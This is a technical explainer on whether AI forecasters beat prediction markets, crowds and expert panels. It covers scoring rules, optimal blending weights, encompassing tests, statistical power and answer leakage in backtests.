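# Can AI forecasters tell when they are better than a market, a crowd or experts?

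## The question, the reference forecasts and how forecasts are scored

An AI forecaster is a system, usually built around a large language model, that estimates the probability of future events. Many events already have a probability estimate from a market price, a crowd's average guess, an expert panel or a statistical model. This estimate is called the reference forecast. The AI is useful only to the extent that it can improve on it.

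*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is about to decide on interest rates. A prediction market gives a 70% chance of a cut, a language model gives 55%, and someone with money or a budget at stake has to decide what probability to use. People already face such choices in practice. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, an online forecasting community and three commercial AI systems side by side.

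Whether to move away from 70% depends first on whether the model has an advantage over the market on any kind of question. If it does, someone still has to identify those questions beforehand, perhaps by topic or by how many people trade in the market. It would be convenient if the model could estimate beforehand whether its own forecast will beat the reference. But a model may have real advantages that nobody finds until the outcomes are known, which is too late to use them. Or a statistician with a long record of past forecasts may find them even though the model's own confidence is no guide.

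### Four kinds of reference forecast

**Market prices.** Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Contracts with different thresholds can be combined to give the probability of a range. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. In July 2025, a contract that would pay if the Fed's rate was above 4% in December 2025 last traded at 40 cents, and one for a rate above 4.25% last traded at 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% probability of a target range of 4% to 4.25%.

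A market price is hard to beat because anyone who knows it is wrong can make money by trading, and the trade moves the price. The price is not an average of opinions, so it can be accurate even if the traders don't resemble the public. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examined Kalshi's trading records for the 2024 US elections. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30, but those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to the politics of their home areas. Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model in the presidential race, both nationally and in the seven battleground states. The national comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it scores a month of daily forecasts on a single outcome. Donald Trump's chance of winning was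 5 to 10 points higher in the markets than in the models, and he won. The record on interest rates covers more separate events. Diercks and colleagues found that, on the day before every Fed meeting since 2022, the outcome with the highest probability on Kalshi was the one that happened.

Prices are weaker forecasts where little money is at stake. Crane and Strumpf's exception is 24 contracts on House districts, which drew under $250,000 in total and did worse than a poll-based model. A price can also include a premium, because some traders will pay extra for a contract that insures them against a bad outcome. Reliability also varies with the setting. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million trades on sports contracts and found that prices matched the frequency of outcomes well in the middle of a contract's life and poorly near its end. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*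 (2026), which covers 353 million trades, also treats the reliability of a price as dependent on the topic, the time left and the amount of trading.

**Crowd averages.** Forecasting sites such as Metaculus collect probabilities from many people, without betting, and publish a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Averaging explains much of the strength of crowds. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose three people put the rate cut at 50%, 70% and 90%, and the cut happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117, and the variance of their forecasts is about 0.027. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, the difference between the two.

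So the average can never do worse than its members do on average. One member may well beat it, as the person at 90% did here, but it is hard to know in advance which one will. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the site's crowd forecast reached the 99.5th percentile of a large public contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. Metaculus is reporting on its own product, but the results fit the arithmetic.

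Under the formula, a more varied crowd is not necessarily more accurate, because variety can also increase the members' own errors. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) finds no meaningful link between the spread of estimates and the crowd's error. Averaged probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%, as *Forecasting* (2020) describes. If five people each have a different piece of evidence for a cut and each says 70%, the combined evidence may justify 85%, but the average is still 70%.

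**Expert panels.** A panel may consist of specialists, such as the economists Bloomberg polls before each inflation release, or of people chosen for their forecasting record. Researchers call people in the second group superforecasters. Metaculus calls the ones it pays Pros, and it used ten of them as its human benchmark in the spring of 2026. Such panels are hard to beat because their members are selected for past accuracy and averaging improves their forecasts.

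Whether generalists of this kind beat specialists is less certain than many accounts suggest. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) summarises the literature as showing that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* is more cautious. It reports that only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and that the forecasters' edge was about 3%. A more practical weakness of expert forecasts is their age. The New York Fed surveys market participants about every six weeks, so an AI system that reads this morning's news may beat last month's survey without having better judgment.

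**Statistical models** extend past data forward. The simplest assumes that the latest value will persist; others follow trends or fit how each value depends on earlier ones. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, still count the classical methods among the strong baselines that need little computing, and cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several hybrid systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A statistical model uses the whole history of a series and is not biased by vivid stories, but it cannot use information that appears only in text. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a property's price from comparable sales. If a news article then reports that a nearby building's foundations are shifting, anyone who reads it would expect the price to fall, but the model's prediction would not change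 because the sales data do not contain the news.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and in this form lower is again better. The two forecasts for the rate cut would score as follows.

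| Forecast | Brier, if cut | Brier, if no cut | Log, if cut | Log, if no cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Model, 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The market scores better if the cut comes and the model scores better if it does not, so a single meeting is very weak evidence of which forecast was better. The better forecast is the one with the better expected score. If the true chance of a cut is *p*, a forecast *f* has an expected Brier score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *f* equals *p*, and the second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. In the example, the market has the better expected score whenever the true chance is above 62.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

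This is also why exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70% and a worse 0.25 from saying 90%. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) note in *ForecastBench* that the Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that only an honest forecast gives the best expected score. (ForecastBench is a public test that scores AI systems and people on questions still open when they answer.) The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes extreme errors more heavily. When an event fails to happen, a forecast of 99% instead of 95% raises the Brier score only from 0.90 to 0.98, while the log penalty rises from 3.0 to 4.6 and has no upper limit.

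A raw score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. In Tiwari and colleagues' data, the reference forecasts score about 0.06 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 0.24 on questions about share prices. A score of 0.24 is hardly better than a coin toss, but more because share prices are unpredictable than because the forecaster is poor.

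The Brier skill score deals with this by dividing the forecaster's Brier score by the reference's over the same questions and subtracting the result from one. On the rate cut alone, the model's skill score against the market would be −125% if the cut came and +38% if it did not. Because one question can swing the score this much, it is computed only over many. Over 4,974 questions, Tiwari and colleagues' best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946 against 0.0757 for the reference, which gives a skill score of about −25%.

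Calibration is a different property, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If half of all questions resolve yes, forecasting 50% on every one is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who sorts the same questions into likely ones at 90% and unlikely ones at 10%, and is right about those rates, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09. Statisticians call this ability to separate likely from unlikely events sharpness.

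The market and the model could therefore both be calibrated and still disagree about the rate cut. Events the market prices at 70% might happen 70% of the time, and events the model puts at 55% might happen 55% of the time, because those are different sets of events. Neither record shows how often a cut comes when the market is at 70% *and* the model is at 55%, which is the number we need for the decision. Poor calibration in the reference can also mislead. If a crowd's averages are too close to 50%, anyone can beat them by moving each one further from 50%, without knowing anything about the events. Tiwari and colleagues therefore correct the reference's calibration first and credit the language models only with what they add after that.

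### What an AI forecaster consists of

AI forecasters are normally built on a general-purpose model sold by one of the large AI companies. The builder writes a program that searches the news, gives the model what it finds, asks for a probability, repeats this several times and combines the answers. Repetition helps because a single run may miss an important article or start from the wrong historical rate. Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, have several agents search independently and a supervising agent look up the facts they disagree on. A final statistical step moves the result away from 50%, because the models they used gave probabilities too close to it. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes a simpler design by the AI company xAI, which averages eight forecasts made with web search and a few other tools.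 It also describes a system by the company Cassi that uses more than one model and reconsiders its answer if it differs much from the market price. Because of that check, the system's forecasts are not independent of the market price when it serves as the reference.

All this costs little compared with a human panel. According to Astral Codex Ten, a commercial system took five minutes and $8 to forecast whether the common cold could be halved by 2040, and its answer of 7% cited 212 sources. Builders disagree on the best method. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that prize-winners in a Metaculus tournament in late 2025 made about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for the rest. A season later, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* compared 33 features of the competing bots with their scores and found no statistically significant links after correcting for the number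 of features tested.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best of these systems now score about as well as superforecasters on that benchmark. But an AI can be worth consulting even if its average score is worse than the reference's. Tiwari and colleagues tested fairly small models without news search, and the best of them was 25% worse than the reference. Blending the models with the reference still gave forecasts 3.35% better than the reference alone.

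Averages also hide how much the gap between two forecasters varies from question to question. In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of 99 questions, but the average gap was close to zero because many of the bots' wins were larger. Some of those wins will have been luck, but if even part of the pattern is predictable, it can be used to improve forecasts. For example, a model might be worse than the market by 0.02 Brier points on 80 questions and better by 0.05 on the other 20. Using the model on all 100 would raise the average error by 0.006 compared with using the market alone. Using it only on the 20 questions where it is better, and the market price on the rest, would lower the average error by 0.01. Using it on 20 questions picked at random would, on average, raise the error slightly.

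## Two meanings of outperforming: replacing a forecast and adding to it

Someone who needs a probability for the rate cut can move part of the way from the market's 70% towards the model's 55%, instead of choosing one or the other. A model that is too inaccurate to replace the market may still justify a small move.

Tiwari and colleagues call the two cases replacement advantage and combination value. Replacement advantage is the reference's Brier score minus the model's, so it is positive when the model is the better forecaster on its own. Combination value is the reference's Brier score minus the score of the best possible blend of the two forecasts. Both are averages over a set of questions, and a model may have an advantage on one set and none on another.

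### The best weight on the model

For each question, let *g* be the reference forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome (1 or 0). The disagreement is *d* = *f* − *g* and the reference's error is *e* = *g* − *y*. A blend that gives the model weight *w* is *g* + *wd*, so a weight of 0 keeps the reference forecast and a weight of 1 replaces it with the model's. For the rate cut, *d* is −0.15, so a weight of 0.25 gives a forecast of 66.25%.

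The blend's error is *e* + *wd*. Squaring this and averaging over all questions gives:

Brier score of the blend = *B* + 2*wM* + *w*²*A*

Here *B* is the reference's Brier score, *A* is the mean of *d*² and *M* is the mean of *d* × *e*. *A* measures how far apart the two forecasts are. A negative *M* means that the model tends to depart from the reference in the direction of the outcome. For example, if the reference is too high, *e* is positive and a model that forecasts lower has a negative *d*, so *d* × *e* is negative.

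We can learn very little about *M* from a single question. For the rate cut, *d* × *e* is 0.045 if the cut comes and −0.105 if it does not. If the market's 70% is exactly right, the expected value of *d* × *e* is zero, and the model's disagreement adds nothing useful to the market's forecast.

The formula describes a parabola in *w*. Its lowest point is where the slope, 2*M* + 2*wA*, equals zero, so the best weight is −*M*/*A*. Using that weight lowers the score by *M*²/*A*, which is the combination value.

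A weight of 1 gives the model's own Brier score, *B* + 2*M* + *A*, which is lower than *B* only if *A* is smaller than −2*M*. So the model alone beats the reference only if its best weight, −*M*/*A*, is above one half, but it has combination value whenever that weight is not zero.

Suppose *A* is 0.04, *M* is −0.01 and the reference's Brier score is 0.08. The two forecasts then typically differ by about 20 percentage points, and the best weight is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25.

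| Weight on the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 (reference alone) | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.0775 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.0875 |
| 1 (model alone) | 0.10 |

The model alone is clearly worse than the reference, with a replacement advantage of −0.02, but the best blend of the two improves on the reference by 0.0025, or about 3%. Blending helps a little when the model's weight is between 0 and 0.5 and hurts when it is above 0.5.

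The best weight on the model can also be negative. If *M* is positive, the model's disagreements tend to point the wrong way, and the blend improves by moving away from the model. Using such a model would require a long record of consistent mistakes.

Alur and colleagues found a case much like the example. On a set of heavily traded markets, the market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and their system scored 0.126. They fitted the two weights to the outcomes, requiring both to be at least zero and to add up to one. The system received a weight of 0.33, and the blend scored 0.106, better than either forecast. This matches the formula, in which a gap of 0.015 and a best weight of 0.33 imply an *A* of about 0.044 and a gain of about 0.005. They forecast each question with weights estimated from the other questions, so the blend's score is a fair test.

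They found the reverse on ForecastBench's market questions. The system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and the system received a weight of 0.87 in the blend. But the blend scored 0.079, worse than the system alone. A blend with ideal weights can never be worse than either of its parts, so the loss came from having to estimate the weights. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight ran from 0.42 to 1.

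### Why a weaker forecast can be worth keeping

The idea is much older than language models. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and got a lower squared error than either set had alone. They objected to the usual practice of keeping the better forecast and discarding the other, because the discarded one "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may use data that the other forecast ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They were less confident about the second case, where combining the forecasts improves on the better one only in some cases.

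*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the fifty years of research that followed. The optimal weights depend on how large each forecaster's errors are and how strongly the errors are correlated. With two unbiased forecasts, the weaker one should get a positive weight if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the better forecast's typical error to the weaker one's. In the example above, that ratio is 0.89 and the correlation is 0.78, so the model gets some weight. Correlations this high are normal on yes/no questions, because a surprising outcome gives both forecasts large errors. Wang and colleagues add that combining is unlikely to help much if all the forecasts come from similar methods and the same information, which is a concern for a language model that reads the same news as the traders.

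Their review also describes a long-standing puzzle: simple averages, which give every forecast the same weight, often beat weights carefully estimated from past data. The parabola partly explains why. Missing the best weight by some amount raises the combined forecast's error by *A* times the square of that amount. If two forecasters are about equally good, the best weight is near one half, so a simple average adds almost no error. Sampling error in estimated weights can easily add more.

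A simple average is a poor choice when one forecaster is clearly better. In the example, it removes all the benefit of using the model. But estimating a better weight requires resolved questions. If the questions are independent and the errors are no larger where the forecasts disagree, estimation error raises the expected Brier score by roughly the blend's Brier score divided by the number of past questions. The blend with an estimated weight would need about 30 past questions to match the reference alone, and about 300 to keep nine-tenths of the gain.

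### When the reference already contains everything

Economists say that one forecast encompasses another if adding the second to the first does not reduce the error. The reference therefore encompasses the model if the best weight on the model is zero. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) extends encompassing tests from forecasts of quantities such as inflation to forecasts of probabilities. One version uses a regression to predict the reference's misses (*y* − *g*) from the model's disagreement with it (*f* − *g*). The regression includes a constant to allow for bias, but its slope is otherwise the best weight defined above. The test checks whether that slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

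In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026), adding Polymarket's prices on weekly hospitalization rates did not seem to improve the reference forecast, FluSight, which combines many research groups' flu forecasts and is run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The best blend of the two gave the market no weight under either the Brier score or the log score, even though the weight was chosen after the outcomes were known, which favours the market. However, the study covered only 16 markets from a single season, with about $15,000 to $25,000 traded in an average week.

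Comparing accuracy alone cannot show whether a market encompasses a language model. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, collected search results for open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, and later had language models forecast from those results without seeing the market price. Every model was less accurate than the market. By the formula, each model's best weight was therefore below one half, but it could still be above zero, as it was for Alur and colleagues' system on heavily traded markets.

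A positive combination value does not prove that the model has new information either. Suppose a crowd forecasts 70% on half of the questions and 30% on the rest, and the events happen 85% and 15% of the time, respectively. A model that forecasts 80% and 20% on the same questions adds no information to the crowd's forecasts. Yet its best weight is 1.5 and its combination value is 0.0225, entirely from moving the crowd's forecasts further from 50%. Recalibrating the reference first, as Tiwari and colleagues do, avoids crediting the model for this correction.

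The choice of test matters for the same reason. In the version described above, the two weights must add up to one. Clements and Harvey prefer a more general regression that leaves the reference's weight free, so it can make an overly cautious reference forecast more extreme before measuring what the model adds. In the cases they worked through, the versions agreed when each forecast made the best use of its own information, but could disagree otherwise.

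### What a model adds beyond a price

A website that ranks forecasters might try to measure this by subtracting each forecaster's Brier score from the market's. The difference shows who beat the market, but it cannot change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because the market's average score on those questions is the same for everyone. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves this in a line of algebra. If the market scores 0.08 and two models score 0.10 and 0.081, their margins are −0.02 and −0.001, and the second model is still ahead. The Brier skill score cannot change the ranking either, since it divides everyone's score by the same number.

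If forecasters choose different questions, subtracting the market's score can change their ranking, but only because some chose questions on which the market did badly. A standard adjustment for question difficulty removes the market's score from the comparison.

The ranking may be the wrong way round for someone who already has the market price. Suppose the model that scores 0.10 is the one from the earlier example, which improves the best blend by 0.0025. The other model copies the price and adds small random errors, so it ranks higher even though its *M* is zero and it contributes nothing. Vaticinus Research found something similar on ForecastBench's July 2024 questions, where 14 of the 15 highest-ranked model set-ups had the market price in their instructions.

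A better measure for this purpose is the incremental log-likelihood. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the price and the model's forecast to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcomes from the price alone, and record the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what happened.
3. Fit a second regression that uses both the price and the model's forecast, and record the same average.
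4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is measured in nats. A gain of 0.05 nats means the probability given to the actual outcomes is about 5% higher on (geometric) average, for example 63% instead of 60%. Gamblers used a similar approach long before language models. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, describes how to combine a statistical model of horse races with the probabilities implied by the public's bets, and how to measure the improvement.

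The first regression can stretch or shift the prices, so the model gets no credit for fixing simple miscalibration. Vaticinus Research, whose authors build forecasting systems, accepts that the measure may still reward a model for correcting other known biases in prices. The measure also works well for a model that stays close to the price. *d* is then tiny and the best weight is hard to estimate, but the improvement in fit is still clearly small.

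Adding a second forecast to a regression never worsens its fit to its own data, and usually improves it slightly by chance. For a model that adds no information, the expected false gain is 1/(2*N*) nats per question, where *N* is the number of questions. That is 0.02 nats with 25 questions and 0.002 with 250, so small samples make a forecaster look better than it is unless the analysis subtracts this amount.

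Even then, the measure is too noisy to rank individual models. Vaticinus Research split the questions into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.22 for the weight in an encompassing regression and only 0.09 for incremental log-likelihood. Vaticinus Research therefore uses the measure only for groups of forecasters with thousands of forecasts in total. A positive result also doesn't mean that a model's raw probabilities are safe to use, because the regression corrects any overconfidence in them before measuring what they add.

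### Predicting which forecast will be better

A model that is no better overall than the forecast it would replace can still be worth using on some questions, if something known beforehand, such as trading volume, shows which ones.

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test for this situation. Earlier tests compared the average accuracy of two forecasts. Researchers can also use this one to ask, "can we predict which forecast will be more accurate at a future date?"

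Their 2003 working version explains the procedure. For each past question, the analyst records the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors, along with facts that were available when the forecasts were made, such as trading volume or which forecaster had recently done better. A regression then predicts the difference from those facts. If the facts have no predictive power and the average difference is zero, there is no basis for choosing between the forecasts. If they do have predictive power, the analyst can use the same regression to estimate the difference for the next question and choose the forecast with the lower expected error.

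The test can only find patterns that involve the facts the analyst includes. If the model's advantage depends on trading volume but the regression includes only the question's topic, the test may miss the pattern. Adding many irrelevant facts also makes a real pattern harder to detect. Giacomini and White had in mind repeated forecasts of the same quantities, such as monthly inflation. Questions on a forecasting site are mostly about different events, so the analyst has to rely on features the questions share.

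The working paper also proves that the rate-cut result holds in general. Two different forecasts have the same expected squared error only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. On a single question, the best weight to give the model is the distance from the reference forecast to the true chance, as a fraction of the distance from the reference forecast to the model's. The model is therefore the better choice when its best weight is more than one half.

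### Winning often and gaining on average

How often a model beats the reference can be a misleading measure of its skill. On a yes/no question, a model that gives a higher probability than the reference wins whenever the event happens and loses whenever it does not, no matter how good the forecast was. The reverse is true if it gives a lower probability.

Suppose the reference forecast is 10%, the model's forecast is 30%, and the true chance is 30%. If the event happens, the model's squared error is 0.49 against 0.81 for the reference, a gain of 0.32. If it does not happen, the errors are 0.09 and 0.01, a loss of 0.08. The model has the smaller error only 30% of the time, but its average gain is 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08, or 0.04. The average gain is positive whenever the true chance is above 20%.

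A model can also beat the market on most questions and still have a worse average score. If the market correctly prices a set of unlikely events at 10%, a model that always forecasts 0% will be closer to the outcome on nine questions out of ten. But its Brier score will be 0.01 worse than the market's, and it will receive an infinite penalty under the log score the first time one of the events happens. A high win rate may therefore show only that a model gives lower probabilities than the reference on questions that usually resolve "no".

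For the same reason, a rule that picks questions by the chance of winning may pick the wrong ones, so a gate should estimate the size of the gain instead. Tiwari and colleagues note that ranking questions by the probability of a win does not generally rank them by expected improvement.

The distinction also affects what we can learn by asking a forecaster whether it will beat the reference. A forecaster that stands by its forecast of 30% against a reference of 10% should put its chance of winning at 30%, which only repeats the forecast. It should also expect an average gain of (*f* − *g*)², or 0.04. This gain is positive whenever the two forecasts differ, so a forecaster that fully trusts its own probabilities will expect to improve on the reference on every such question.

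The answer is informative only if the forecaster treats the reference as evidence. If seeing the market's 10% lowers its estimate from 30% to 15%, it should expect its original forecast's Brier score to be 0.02 worse than the market's. But once it has revised its estimate, it could simply report 15%.

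## Telling a real advantage from luck, leaked answers and copied prices

A model can score better than the reference on past questions and still not help on new ones. It may have been lucky, the outcomes may have leaked through its training data or a misdated web page, or it may have copied the market price, which adds nothing for someone who already has it. Any of these could produce gains as small as those in the earlier examples, where the best blend lowered the Brier score by 0.0025 and using the model only where it was better lowered it by 0.01.

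### Luck

Researchers compare two forecasters on the same questions with a paired test. For each question, they subtract the model's squared error from the reference's, so a positive difference means the model was more accurate. The average difference estimates the model's advantage. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the average, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the average is more than about two standard errors above zero, luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

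Pairing helps because hard questions give both forecasters large errors, and subtracting one score from the other on each question removes much of that shared variation. Karger and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one model beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. A paired test detects that difference however much both models' scores vary from question to question.

The remaining variation is still large compared with the gain. For the rate cut, the difference is −0.11 if the cut happens and +0.19 if it doesn't, a gap of 0.3. If both outcomes are equally likely, its standard deviation is 0.15.

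Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. In its simplest form it is:

Number of questions = (2.8 × spread ÷ gain)²

The spread is the standard deviation of the differences. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (its "power"). With a spread of 0.15 and a true gain of 0.01, the test needs (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42², or about 1,760 questions.

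If the model has this advantage on only a tenth of questions, the test needs 1,760 questions of that kind, or about 17,600 in total. Confirming a larger advantage takes far fewer questions.

| True gain on the questions where the model is used | Questions of that kind needed | Questions to ask if a tenth are of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,760 | 17,600 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 4,400 |
| 0.05 | 70 | 700 |

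The spread depends mainly on how far apart the forecasts are. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that chance moves the average difference by no more than the typical gap between the two forecasts divided by the square root of the number of questions. A model that stays close to the market therefore has a small spread, but it can also beat the market by only a little. If a model always gives the true probability on questions that are close to even, confirming its advantage takes about 350 questions when it differs from the market by 15 percentage points, and about 3,100 when it differs by 5.

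MacKay won his mathematics department's contest to predict the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002 in the average Brier score over 64 matches. His rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. The runner-up, his head of department, had been submitting probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds.

Tests of AI forecasters often use too few questions to detect small improvements reliably. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether deliberation between language models improved their forecasts on 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the log score, the change had to be at least 0.023 to 0.061, depending on the set-up. The observed changes were between 0.008 and 0.022, and only one of the four was statistically significant.

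These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. A forecasting site may ask whether the Fed will cut rates in September, whether it will cut by half a point and whether its rate will be below 4% in December. One surprising inflation report could decide all three. If 1,760 questions came in groups of ten that always resolved the same way, they would provide only as much evidence as 176 independent questions.

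The standard remedy is to cluster related questions. The analyst adds up the deviations from the average within each group, squares each group's total and calculates the standard error from those squares. Miller found that this made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test, where many questions were about the same passage. The test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the unclustered calculation implied. Karger and colleagues treat the questions as independent in their tests for ForecastBench. They acknowledge that this may overstate their confidence, but expect the variety of topics to limit the problem.

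Clustering cannot help when a single event affects most of the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test that starts in September 2024 and asks about American politics in 2025. A forecaster could assume that one party will win the presidential election and base every other answer on that. It would do very badly half the time, but would have a better chance of coming first than a forecaster that allowed for either party winning. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods with different starting dates, so that no one event decides all the results.

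### Searching for winners

A 5% false-positive rate applies to one test. If a model has no advantage on any of 20 topics and an analyst tests each one separately, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a statistically significant advantage.

The false advantage can also be large. Suppose the analyst has 400 past questions, 20 on each of 20 topics, and the spread is again 0.15. Each topic's average then has a standard error of about 0.034. Even if the model is no better than the reference on any topic, the best-looking topic will typically show a gain of about 0.06. That is more than the 0.05 gain on 20 questions that made selective use of a model worthwhile in the earlier example.

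The most reliable way to check for luck is to use the first set of questions only to choose the topic, then measure the gain on new ones. If the advantage was luck, it will shrink to around zero. The new questions should ideally come from a later period, because if the analyst splits one set at random, the same event may decide questions in both halves, and a lucky guess about it will look like skill in both.

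When no new questions are available, the analyst can demand stronger evidence from each test. Each test produces a p-value, the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if there were no real advantage. The Bonferroni correction accepts a result only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, aiming to keep false positives to about 5% of the results it accepts. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that amount, and so on. It then accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold.

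Picking the top system on a leaderboard is the same kind of search, even if nobody runs a test. If 100 equally good systems each have a standard error of 0.01, the one at the top will on average look 0.025 better than it is. Paleka and colleagues add that systems that took large, related risks are more likely to finish at the top. They quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible.

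### Leaked answers

A live test means collecting forecasts before the events happen and then waiting for the outcomes. Because the wait can last months, developers often use backtests, in which they ask the model about events that have already happened and try to keep the outcomes from it. Hiding the outcomes is difficult for several reasons.

**The question itself may give away the answer.** Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because the question has already resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset of past questions, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. Questions written from later news reports can be worse, since the news mostly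 covers things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

**The outcome may be in the model's training data.** AI companies publish cutoff dates for their models' training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are only approximate. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. They note that it could have guessed the date from earlier news.

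Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem of leaked answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because language models cannot reliably judge when they learned something. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested the instruction with nine models on 470 resolved Metaculus questions. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on questions from before and after their training cutoffs, but they did not.

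However, a gap of this kind can also appear without leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied a similar before-and-after check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. None of the models could have memorized the answers, but four of them still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 Brier points. The likely reason is that a model's legitimate knowledge of the world gradually goes out of date after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage either.

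Even a partial leak of the answer can distort a score substantially. Suppose a model would have forecast 30% without the leak, and the event happened. Its Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, would have been 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, cuts the score by three-quarters, to about 0.12, while full knowledge of the answer would cut it to 0. In general, a leak that moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome reduces the squared error by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*).

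To measure the effect of leaked answers, researchers trained two copies of a language model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, as much as the whole advantage in the sample-size example. Sixteen improved it by about 0.04.

The benefit of leakage was largest on the hardest questions. With 64 leaked documents per question, it was 0.128 on the hardest fifth and 0.010 on the easiest. Leakage helps most where the outcome was a surprise, so anyone looking for questions on which a model beats the market can mistake it for a real advantage on certain kinds of question. A gate based on such a backtest would favor the model on the kinds of question where leaked answers had helped it.

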